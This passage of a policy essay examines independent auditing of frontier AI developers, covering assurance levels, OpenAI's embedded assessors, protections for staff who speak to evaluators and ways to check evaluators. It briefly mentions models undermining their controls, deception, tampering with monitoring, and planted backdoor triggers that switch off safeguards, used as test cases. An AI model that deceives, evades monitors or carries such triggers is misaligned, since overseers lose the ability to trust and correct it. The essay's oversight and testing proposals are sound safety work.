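| Staff | Whether people follow the written policies, and what the documents leave out |

Without this range, an evaluator can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer's best-known product may be safe while a version customized for one customer has weaker limits. They add that a company may change a filter or connect a model to a new tool after the test, so that the report describes a system no longer in use.

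### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much a reader can rely on their conclusions. The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, some internal documents, a few key staff | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
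| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data, internal messages about safety, any relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
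| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computing, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon, and considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

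Measured against these levels, some current promises mean little. The Accord requires each company to hire an auditor but sets no level, so a three-week test of one product would satisfy it. Google's auditors would work from predefined documents, and their audits would fall short of AAL-1 unless they could also test the models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditors of large developers would have wide enough access to reach AAL-2 or higher, but they would only check whether a company follows its own framework. Only the largest developers would also need a licensed IVO, which would assess every six months whether their safeguards are adequate.

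Cost is not a good reason to stay at the lowest assurance level. If AAL-3 cost $5 million a year for each company, auditing a dozen companies would cost $60 million, about 4% of FINRA's annual budget. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle. AAL-3 auditors would also need to be trusted more, because they would know more about a company's plans than most of its employees do. AAL-3 also requires funding from someone other than the audited company, which a levy would provide.

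### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the Accord.

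The access is much better than outsiders had before. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. They will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will set its own priorities in studying bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning (training by reward) run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz reasonably compares its role to contract work.

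The assessors still have far less access than an employee does. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before they have any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

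Under the publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms that information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo has no access to the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined a request for confirmation and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule fairly protects the company against rumour, but Apollo should also have a right to the records that would prove or disprove the story.

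In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies time to do this, often 90 days. A fixed limit is important because without one, a company could postpone the report by saying the problem is not yet fixed.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

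Access to staff is of little use if they are afraid to talk. A dispute at OpenAI raised this problem in October 2026, after the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

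Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason, given orally, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting work. Wang said that the company cited use of that access as the reason, although Wang had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking information to the press and said that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

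OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if Korbak shared something with METR that OpenAI's rules did not allow.

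The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI included METR in its programme a month later, so the first fear did not come true. The access is narrower than Altman had promised, but there is no evidence that the dismissals caused this.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the firings exposed the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral in the dispute, but the argument does not depend on who was right. An employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question can see that the person who served as a company's contact with its evaluator lost their job, and that nobody independent ruled on why.

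Laws in other industries protect such employees. American nuclear workers who raise safety concerns can complain to the Labor Department if their employer punishes them. If a worker shows that raising the concern contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. SEC rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the agency.

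Copying these laws would leave a gap, because they mostly protect reports to government, and METR is a private organization. California's SB 53 has the same gap. It protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but it does not mention outside evaluators. An AI statute should explicitly protect employees who report to designated evaluators.

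Companies must still be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. The agreement between the developer and the evaluator could list what staff may discuss, and anything on the list would be protected. If the company dismissed someone who had spoken to the evaluator in the past year, it would have to give its reasons in writing to the supervisor, who could hear both sides in private. This would have helped OpenAI too, if its account is correct, because an independent official could have confirmed it without revealing anything sensitive.

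### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access. Someone who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. An evaluator that works for several developers could also pass one's ideas to another, even by accident.

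Much of the risk to confidential information can be managed. Evaluators can work on company premises, on devices the company supplies and monitors. Companies planning a merger already use *clean teams*, whose members see a rival's confidential information and stay out of the decisions it could influence. Software can also let evaluators test a model without seeing it, and hide the tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

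In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compare nine American audit systems and find that government does more of the auditing itself where information is sensitive, claims are expensive to verify, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They therefore recommend that public bodies run the model tests that need the deepest access. Private firms, under public oversight, could examine governance and security, and test models from the outside.

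The study describes who does the auditing but does not measure how well they do it. Its examples of heavy government involvement include aviation, where Boeing's own employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX. The recommendation still makes sense for AI, partly because federal employees can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets they learn at work, which should reassure companies more than a contract would. The drawbacks are political pressure and staffing. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for the work.

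A company should not rule on its own claims to secrecy, whoever does the testing. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes to a neutral arbitrator. A company that objected to a request would have to suggest another way to provide the same evidence, and the arbitrator would decide whether the alternative was good enough. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who request data from large online platforms.

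### When the evidence is missing

Evaluators sometimes cannot get the evidence they need. Michigan's state auditor had this problem with an algorithm that the state's unemployment agency used. The agency depended on the outside company that had built the system and could not supply credible, complete data on time, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result of an evaluation, so that the report lists what passed, what failed and what nobody could judge. Otherwise, an evaluator with incomplete evidence would have to either guess or report only on what it could judge, and readers might take that partial report for a pass.

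Brundage and colleagues go further. They argue that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an *adverse inference*, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company. This is fairer than answering "insufficient evidence" when the company has the information and will not share it, but "insufficient evidence" is the honest answer when nobody knows how to measure a risk.

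Either result needs a consequence, because otherwise a developer that expects to fail would prefer a finding of "insufficient evidence". In financial auditing, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion, but the SEC does not accept accounts without one, so a listed company gains nothing by withholding its books. Similarly, an AI statute could treat a compulsory evaluation as unfinished until the evaluator can reach a conclusion. For risks that nobody can yet measure, the supervisor would have to decide, and announce publicly, whether the release may go ahead.

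### Checking the AI evaluators

Validation surveys would be harder to run for AI than for hospitals, since Medicare can sample from thousands of hospitals and an AI supervisor might have only a dozen developers. But the supervisor could make its own test cases by training models to have hidden flaws, such as a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards, and asking each designated evaluator to examine them. Because the supervisor would know how many flaws it had planted, it could calculate the share that each evaluator missed, which Medicare's disparity rate obscures. Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar proficiency tests for individual evaluators, modelled on those for forensic laboratories.

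Evaluators might try harder on such tests than on work for a paying client. The supervisor would therefore also need to repeat part of their real work, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors, and to have the power to remove evaluators who do badly.

Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, the law does not name an authority to approve them. California will approve evaluators and can suspend them, but does not require anyone to hire one.

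The public also needs more than a list of approved evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the oversight body, and publish a standard statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. This would protect sensitive details, but readers would still rely on the oversight body to notice a bad evaluation. The supervisor should therefore publish each evaluator's record on the planted flaws and repeated tests. An independent auditor such as the GAO should have the right to read the full reports so that it can check the supervisor as well.
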